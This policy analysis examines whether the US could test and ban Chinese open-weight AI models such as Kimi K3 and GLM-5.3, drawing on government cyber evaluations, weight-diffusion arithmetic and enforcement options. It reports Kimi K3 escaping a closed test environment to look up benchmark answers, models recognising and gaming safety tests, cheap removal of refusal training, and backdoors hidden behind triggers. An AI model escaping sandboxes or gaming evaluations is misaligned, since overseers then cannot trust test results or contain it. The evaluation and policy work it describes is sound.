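The first of the two main tests in the joint assessment was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The stages range from triggering a crash, to reading and writing memory that should be off limits, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

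*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 earned 32.2% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so all of its credit was for partial progress. The American models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's result is reassuring about amateurs who need a working exploit, but less so about skilled attackers who could complete one by hand. The test also provides little evidence about the ability to find new flaws, because the patch shows the model where to look.

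The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with 17 for K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 had done less than half the work by step 17.

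K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable American models had done so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a failed attempt might alert a real company's security team, while the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders also made sure the attack could be completed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

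The testers called the assessment preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'. They had again switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, while K3's own safeguards did not interfere with the tests. An ordinary user choosing between K3 and an American service would therefore find a smaller difference in usable hacking help than the scores suggest.

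In his Just Security article, MacCarthy calls for tests for three dangers. The assessment did not cover two of them, biological weapons and escape from human control, so a regulator applying his rule in July would have had government results only on the third.

Once the weights were released, other organisations could run their own tests. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It solved nothing on a harder set that involves finding flaws in real targets. These results fit the government's assessment that K3 could sometimes carry out a long attack but still trailed the best closed models.

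The tests could not show why K3 was weaker at hacking than at most other things. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so if Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, it would have collected few good examples of hacking. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. Moonshot's training records might show which explanation is right.

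### A gap of four to seven months

UK AISI tries to estimate how long defenders have between a hacking ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

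The gap was somewhat larger in the simulated network attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI gave that result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It estimated the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate described models already on the market, and UK AISI cautioned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought in April. By late autumn, Moonshot had gone a long way towards matching them. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, reports that Moonshot's new open-weight model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos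 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department put under export controls on June 12, and about five months later anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of those networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences are too small to show that either model is better. Neither could complete the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

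UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the ability available to everyone had risen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more alarmed and, in a November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That lead is within UK AISI's range, so the disagreement is mostly about whether such a short lead is safe when many companies take longer than five months to replace old software.

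### How outside tests can mislead

Testers can underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to bring out its abilities. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI ran them without the instructions Zhipu recommends. AISI acknowledged that its July results probably understated open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it had not tuned its set-up to them. Comparisons that give every model the same number of attempts also leave out an advantage of cheaper models, which an attacker can run more times for the same money. At July prices, a full-length attempt on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

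Small differences in method would matter if a model's score determined whether it could enter the market. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Under a 23% limit, it would have passed the first and failed the second.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. One, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. This is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for hacking tests, where a working exploit is hard to dispute. But models can cheat on hacking tests too. In August, K3 escaped from a closed test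 environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The escape would inflate K3's score, but it would also give testers a useful warning about the model's behaviour.

Testers may also examine a different version of a model from the one people use. CAISI avoided Zhipu's and DeepSeek's online services and warned that tests on them might give different results, especially for safeguards. It ran a compressed form of GLM-5.2 that Zhipu appears to use, and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Zhipu's published scores. The July 23 assessment of K3, by contrast, examined a hosted model, while Americans later downloaded the weights. Moonshot could have changed the model in between, and testers could find out only by testing the published weights.

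Some behaviour appears only in certain languages or on certain subjects. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English, so testers working only in English would have found the model fairly uncensored.

CAISI found that difference because it knew to look for it. Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model inserted a security flaw into one in every 10,000 programs it wrote, a test of 1,000 programs would miss it about 90% of the time. Deliberate sabotage could be rarer still, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only after seeing a particular phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, far too many to try. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary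 evaluations do not detect.

Outside tests reveal the least about a developer's training and its unreleased models. Moonshot said it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before the open release. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, Constantin reported. K3 had solved 33.3%. Testers can measure the released model, as UK AISI did, but they have to rely on Moonshot for what it removed and how well the other version performs. They also could not have predicted from K3's modest results in July that Moonshot would have a much more capable model by October.

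### Are capability tests enough for a market decision?

A supporter of the market-access rule could reply that the government does not need to know any of this. It would be deciding whether Americans may use a particular model, and testers can measure what Americans can do with it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article in Just Security, takes a similar view. It lists weaknesses such as jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), along with ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and calls them "all measurable".

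Testers mostly don't need the developer's help to assess the risk of deliberate misuse of an open-weight model. The danger comes from what people can do with the model file, and testers have the same file. If K3.1 Pro can break into a simulated company network, a regulator worried about cyberattacks doesn't need to know how Moonshot trained it. The regulator also doesn't need to rely on the developer's safeguards, because it can assume that a determined attacker would remove them.

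However, tests are better at justifying a refusal than an approval. A model that completes an attack during testing is capable of it, but one that fails might still succeed if testers had more time or used other methods. A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring a safety margin below the level it considers dangerous, testing retrained copies and, as MacCarthy proposes, continuing to test after a model reaches the market.

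The claim about backdoors is harder to accept. Testers can measure how a model responds to triggers they know or suspect, but a clean result does not rule out other triggers. Full access to training records might not reveal a backdoor either, since a developer that wanted to hide one could alter the records first. A government department that fears sabotage might reasonably decide whether to use a model based on who made it, however well the model did in tests.

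Capability tests are weakest for closed foreign models, because poor performance on a public service might only mean that the filters were working. The developer could relax the filters or replace the model after gaining approval. For these models, the regulator needs the special service with safeguards switched off, and it has more leverage to get it because it can block the developer's access to paying customers. Providing it would require much less of a Chinese company than an inspection would. The weights would stay in China, so the export rules proposed in October would probably not prevent this, although officials have not addressed a version without safeguards.

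Testing cannot establish how much ability is too much. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 was "significantly below" the best American models but could attack a weakly defended business. Officials could reasonably admit K3 because of the first finding or exclude it because of the second. If they had set the limit at the hacking ability of Mythos 5, K3 would have passed in July and K3.1 Pro would have failed. But UK AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on December 8, about a month after Moonshot released the weights.

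## Why published weights stay in circulation

If the U.S. government had refused Kimi K3.1 Pro because of UK AISI's December results, the refusal would have come about a month after Moonshot put the weights online. Moonshot might have agreed to take down its download page, but people who already had the files could have kept running them, altering them and giving copies to others.

MacCarthy's rule works only if a refusal removes a dangerous model from all or most American use. For an open-weight model, that becomes much less likely once the weights are public.

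### What people do with the files

A release begins when the developer uploads the weights to a repository, along with a description and a licence. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) counts 141 files in the release of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu. The company's download page, *GLM-5.3*, includes a few lines of code that fetch them all.

Some people who download a model upload it again, either to their own account on the same repository or to another repository, perhaps in a different country. These mirrors are useful if the original site is slow or goes down. They also prevent any single company from withdrawing the model.

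Many users then compress the weights to fit on cheaper hardware. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the values it can take from 65,536 to 16. This makes the model less precise, but it often works nearly as well and takes up a quarter of the space. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, offers compressed versions of Zhipu's model on its own page, *GLM 5.3 GGUF*.

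Other users train the model further. A retailer might train it on old customer complaints so that it answers new ones in the company's style. Whoever does this can publish the result under a new name, and other people can compress or retrain that version. At some point a company builds one of these models into a product, and its customers see only the product's name.

The developer has no technical control over any of these copies. A weights file is a list of numbers, with no mechanism for checking whether the licence is still valid. Moonshot could delete K3's page, announce that the licence had ended and sue companies that kept using the model, but the copies would run as well as before.

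Closing the official page would still deter some users. A cautious company prefers to download from the developer, because a stranger's copy might contain changes. Casual users may not bother to look for a mirror, but a determined attacker would probably find one.

### How long a copy takes

People often say that published weights spread around the world in minutes. The size of the files gives a way to check this:

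size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. An internet connection that carries one gigabit per second would transfer them in a little over three hours.

The table applies the same calculation to other models and connections. The 753 billion parameter count for GLM-5.3 comes from 吕 (2026), *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*.

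| Model | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | 377 gigabytes | 8 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | 753 gigabytes | 17 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | 3 hours 7 minutes | 19 minutes |

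These are minimum times, since a busy repository may send files more slowly than the user's connection can receive them. Small models download in minutes, as do larger ones at a data centre with a very fast connection. On an ordinary office or home line, the largest models take more like hours, or even a day.

Many people can download at the same time, however, so there may be thousands of copies after the first few hours. Even if the repository removed K3 after a single download, the files could spread quickly. If the person who had them passed them on over a 1-gigabit connection, and everyone who received them did the same, the number of copies would double about every three hours and reach 256 after roughly 25 hours.

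Whether a transfer takes minutes or hours hardly matters to a regulator, because testing takes much longer. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after Zhipu released the weights. In that time, one 1-gigabit line could have transferred K3 about 170 times.

File size limits who can run a model more than who can keep one. At 4 bits per weight, K3 fits on a 2-terabyte drive that anyone can buy. To run it at a useful speed, a user has to hold the weights in the memory of at least 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, a common size in data centres. Most people would have to rent this hardware. American cloud firms would have to obey an American rule, but a user could also rent in another country.

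### Zhipu's warning about GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for about two weeks. Zhipu had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it for longer on more varied tasks. According to Axios, these included finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

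Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, gave Zhipu's own results for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in a separate six-hour test it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. But Zhipu had more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months, from 24.4% with GLM-5.2, without building a new base model.

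Zhipu first gave access to a small group of partners and described three protections it had added: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and extra training that taught the model to refuse malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights.

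The delay was a real precaution, but two of the three protections could do little for the released weights. Request screening and monitoring run outside the model, on Zhipu's own service, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. They can also bypass Zhipu's policy of reserving the most sensitive cyber functions for vetted users. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and people who have the weights can alter it. Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

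*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Zhipu could enforce its own restrictions on the weights for only two weeks.

### What testers found after the release

Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and altered versions appeared online within days, according to Vonk. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. On tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best American result was 44.4%.

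Twelve days later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) made a more alarming comparison, between GLM-5.3 and the company's own Mythos Preview, then five months old. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for the V8 browser engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show that either model is better. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6% and GLM-5.2 at none.

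One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developers.

The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. Both switched off the American models' safeguards, but CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, while Anthropic compared it with one from April. CAISI also took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

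Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that a cheap open competitor is dangerous. But CAISI, which has no such interest, also found the model unusually capable. So did Irregular, which tested the official release on 13 simulated attacks in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

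Irregular's other tests give some reason for caution about the scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what the testers changed, and may do worse on software it has never seen.

### What $4,400 does to a certificate

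According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the U.S. House report of November 2026 on Chinese AI models describes a Zhipu model whose refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

That model is GLM-5.3. The committee chairmen did not name it in their foreword, but both September findings they cited are about it. One is Anthropic's comparison of the model with Mythos Preview, and the other is CAISI's judgement that no earlier open-weight model had matched its cyber capabilities.

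Vonk also reports the same cost, roughly $4,400 in computing for Anthropic to remove most of the model's refusals. He says refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, which differs slightly from the other account, perhaps because the two cover different sets of requests. The altered model answered science questions as well as before. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same work for about $1,200.

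According to the House figures, the original model would carry out about five of every 100 harmful requests, and the altered one would carry out 94 to 97. If a regulator had certified GLM-5.3 because it refused such requests, the certificate would have been accurate for the 141 files that Zhipu published. A bank that ran those files unaltered would get the behaviour the regulator had measured. But the certificate would not protect the bank from an attacker who had spent $4,400 altering another copy.

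Many attackers would not need to spend anything. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The official release also refused none of Irregular's tasks.

A regulator could instead ignore refusals and certify only models too weak to do serious damage even if they refused nothing. GLM-5.3 would have failed such a test if officials had set the limit near the ability of Mythos Preview.

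Further training can make even this kind of certificate outdated. A regulator might have passed GLM-5.2 in July because it scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench, but by mid-August Zhipu had a version of the same base model that scored 54.4%. Most people who retrain models have much less money and expertise than Zhipu. But GLM-5.2's weights were available to anyone, so another well-funded group could have tried the same thing without telling the regulator.

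### What the House committees found about American use

A late refusal would cause more disruption the more widely a model is used. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and they published their findings on November 20, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. This is only a rough guide to American use, because the repository's users are all over the world. Download counts can also overstate use, since an automated system may download the same file every day, or understate it, since a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

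The committees also looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on U.S. servers. One version powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning each cost at least $5,000 to run. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs less than $5,000.

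Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees believe that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China but makes spending a poor measure of how much the models are used.

Anysphere, the third company, makes the Cursor coding platform. It built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere has since described it in a technical report.

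Companies choose these models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and because the best American open-weight model was only tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. The committees called the cases illustrative and, as Bot Mutiny noted, did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

DoorDash's evidence suggests that a ban would be less disruptive than one might expect from the number of models in use. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A market-access rule could give companies a transition period for the slower replacements, but they would first have to know which models they were using.

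### Exact copies and altered ones

A regulator can recognise an exact copy of a tested or banned model by its digital fingerprint, typically a 256-bit number that software computes from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and the chance that two different files have the same fingerprint is negligible.

Fingerprint matching fails once somebody changes the weights. Unsloth's compressed versions behave much like Zhipu's original but have different fingerprints. Even saving the same numbers in a different file format would change the fingerprint. A company could therefore hide a banned model from an automatic check with very little work.

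An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. Light retraining usually changes most weights only slightly, so a lightly retrained derivative of GLM-5.3 would still resemble it closely. Heavy retraining or merging with another model makes the resemblance harder to see. A separate model trained on GLM-5.3's answers, a method called distillation, has its own weights, which may not resemble GLM-5.3's at all.

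Outsiders usually cannot compare a commercial product's weights with another model's because the weights are private. Cursor's customers could question Composer 2 and study its answers, but they could not download it. An outsider still traced it to Moonshot, so concealment can fail even when weights are private, but a regulator would not want to rely on that happening each time.

The government could require companies to declare which models their products contain, and the committees' recommendations include a provenance standard. Anysphere could have complied easily because it knew what it had built on. But a company that downloads a renamed model from a third party may not know that the model descends from GLM-5.3. Each time someone retrains or renames a model, an accurate declaration depends on one more person passing on where it came from.

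The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compared the problem with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. American carriers had installed it widely, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The work was slow, but the equipment could be traced because each radio had a physical location and an owner. The chairmen expected derivatives of AI models to be far harder to trace.

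### Three times to decide

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered the problem of irreversible releases in 2024, when open-weight models were much less capable. It found too little evidence to justify restricting weights at that time, but wanted to keep the option for future models. NTIA's *Recommendations* warned that once an open-weight model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation entirely. Restrictions would therefore work best before the first open-weight model with that capability is released.

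NTIA advised the government to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in the leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. Tests of closed models would then give officials advance notice. In July, AISI estimated that this gap was four to seven months for cyber ability. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

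A gap of that length gives companies time to repair software and officials time to prepare rules, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a particular release. That power depends on whether the developer still has the only copies of the weights.

| When the government decides | Evidence it could have | What a refusal can still prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | Tests on a model that the developer submits | Public use of the service, and public copies of the weights | Use inside the developer's own company, or theft |
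| After the service opens, before the weights are public | Tests through the service, plus anything the developer provides | Public copies of the weights, and further use of the service | Harm already done through the service, or distillation from answers already collected |
| After the weights are public | Full tests on the files, including altered versions | New official downloads, and hosting by firms within U.S. reach | Private use, copying and alteration of existing copies |

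In each case, the refusal works on a foreign developer only if the developer obeys it or wants something that Washington can withhold.

Officials can prevent the most harm by deciding before any release, when the developer can still retrain the model or remove dangerous material from its training data. But they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and they may not even know that a Chinese company's model exists. They would also have less evidence, and wrongly refusing a release does harm too. NTIA warned that restrictions would burden researchers and companies that build on open models, and said the government should require significant evidence of risk before imposing them.

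A service-only period, like Kimi K3's eleven days, is a useful compromise. GLM-5.3's lasted about two weeks, and at first only selected partners had access. Moonshot and Zhipu chose the length themselves, and either could have published the weights on the first day. A market-access rule could set a minimum period, such as 30 days, as a condition of selling in the United States.

A decision made after the weights are public comes late even if testers work quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the model's release. By then, people had been posting altered versions of it for more than two weeks.

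Officials did have some evidence in time, because Zhipu had published its own scores along with its warning. Those scores were fairly accurate. Zhipu reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI later measured 61.1%. A regulator with the power to impose a temporary hold could have used Zhipu's figures to ask for more time to test. But if a warning could trigger a hold, developers would have a reason not to issue one.

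## What a U.S. ban on an open-weight model could still achieve

Suppose Congress had passed MacCarthy's rule in the summer of 2026, and CAISI had then failed GLM-5.3 in September, after copies of the weights had already spread. Whether a ban was still worthwhile would depend on what the government wanted from it. It could have three aims:

- **End lawful commercial use**, so that American companies stop building the model into their products and operations.
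- **Raise the cost for wrongdoers**, so that people who want to do harm find the model harder to get or more expensive to run.
- **Remove the model from the world**, so that nobody can use it anywhere.

### Peng's objection and MacCarthy's reply

Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, argues that a ban would bind only people who obey the law. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," he wrote in a passage that MacCarthy quotes. American companies and researchers would lose the model, while criminals abroad would download it.

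MacCarthy replies that people have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or use a copy hosted by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A U.S. ban can reach all these companies. He expects a ban to drive the model underground, where ordinary businesses would find it as unattractive as stolen credit card numbers. He adds that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people ignore those laws, and that gun bans have greatly improved public safety.

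Peng and MacCarthy agree that a ban would stop legitimate companies from using the model, but they disagree about whether this would do any good. That depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes only from criminals, taking GLM-5.3 away from a travel company protects nobody. But a model can also cause damage when its user means no harm. Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August, and a model that did the same inside a company's network could reach systems the company never meant it to access. A model with a hidden backdoor would be most dangerous to the businesses that trusted it. Peng's objection has little force for a regulator worried about these risks, who mainly needs to influence law-abiding users.

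A ban would do little to deter deliberate misuse, because somebody planning to break into a bank already risks prison, and an extra penalty for using a banned model would hardly change that risk. It could still make casual misuse less convenient. A curious amateur who would have tried GLM-5.3 on an American website might give up if no such site offered it, whereas an organised group would look for a foreign site.

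MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weak because seizing a gun takes it out of circulation and making another takes materials and work, while anyone can easily replace a seized file from another copy. He also mentions copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, which are closer comparisons. Copyright enforcement has pushed pirated films off mainstream sites without eliminating them. Most countries have gone further against abuse images by making possession a crime, and large platforms check uploads against the fingerprints of known images. But those images have no legitimate use and almost every government wants them gone, whereas GLM-5.3 is legal in most of the world and many businesses find it useful. Anyone can also change the model's fingerprint by compressing it.

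MacCarthy largely concedes that a U.S. ban alone could not end a model's availability worldwide. He says the real enforcement problem is the offshore facilities, companies and customers that American law cannot easily reach, and that solving it would take international cooperation.

MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing open-weight models is pointless because people can remove their safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but a closed model's developer can shut down a customer's fine-tuned version, which nobody can do to an altered copy on a private server.

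### Where the government could intervene

The government could enforce a ban at five main points.

| Point of control | What an order could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Take down the official files and exact copies, and block people from uploading them again | Foreign repositories, file-sharing networks, altered versions and existing downloads |
| Cloud firms | Stop them from selling access to the model | Foreign hosts, and customers who rent servers and load the model themselves |
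| App stores | Remove the developer's own app | Websites, installed apps, and apps that use the model without naming it |
| Government purchasing | Keep the model out of agencies and the work contractors do for them | Companies' private business |
| Large deployers | Make banks, hospitals and other large users declare and replace the model | Small companies, and suppliers that do not know what their products contain |

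Orders to repositories and cloud firms would affect the most users. A business that relies on a hosted copy of GLM-5.3 would have to switch as soon as its provider stopped offering the model. A business that runs its own copy could continue for a while, but its lawyers, insurers and larger customers would probably object. A well-enforced ban could therefore end most unconcealed commercial use within months.

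Cloud firms would have more trouble enforcing a ban on customers who rent computing power by the hour. A provider that sells access to GLM-5.3 knows which model it is running, but one that rents out eight chips usually does not see what the customer loads onto them. The government could make providers scan rented machines for banned weights, but this would intrude on every customer's data, and a user could defeat the scan by encrypting or altering the file. Making providers check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power would be more practical. These checks would help investigators after a crime, though they would rarely prevent one.

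The law against TikTok shows how an order to app stores works. Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app in the United States while a Chinese company controlled it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores for almost four weeks in early 2025, but people who already had the app could keep it. Removing the Kimi or DeepSeek app would mostly affect access to the developer's own service and would not affect the availability of the weights.

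### How much memory a model needs

A ban is most likely to make misuse harder when few people own hardware that can run the model. The main constraint is chip memory.

A common data-centre server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

A model with 744 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GLM-5.3, takes up half a byte per parameter at 4 bits:

744 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 372 gigabytes

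It fits easily, leaving 756 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, does not fit:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 gigabytes

K3 would need at least ten of these chips, and therefore a second server, and each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. If every large American provider refused to run K3, an amateur would have trouble finding a legal place in the country to use it.

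But this obstacle shrinks as hardware and compression improve. At 3 bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1,050 gigabytes, so it would just fit on the server, with some loss of quality and little memory left for running it. Eight newer chips, with 288 gigabytes each, hold 2,304 gigabytes, enough for the 4-bit version. Renting eight chips is also fairly cheap, at $576 a day assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

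Smaller derivatives weaken the control further. A developer can distil a much larger model into one with 32 billion parameters, which at 4 bits per parameter needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its 671-billion-parameter R1 model, and in its own tests a 32-billion-parameter derivative beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. A small model would probably lose more of its ability on a long network attack, which requires tracking many steps. It could still be useful for a narrower task, such as writing fraudulent emails or searching code for one type of flaw.

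An attacker who uses a foreign host does not need any hardware. UK AISI found that each successful simulated attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If a ban pushed attackers to a foreign service that charged ten times as much, an attack would cost about $420. That might deter someone who was experimenting, but it would be unlikely to deter a criminal who expected to make thousands of dollars.

### The South Korean bank breaches

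In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI tools to break into several South Korean financial institutions. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more companies (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. The Straits Times later reported that the attacker had targeted at least nine banks (*Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026).

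*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes some of the attacker's files, which the American security firm CrowdStrike found in open directories online. The attacker mainly used ARTEX, an open-source program from China that directs an AI model to look for weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. The model in this case was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also ran GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data. The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers use to check on loans, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work.

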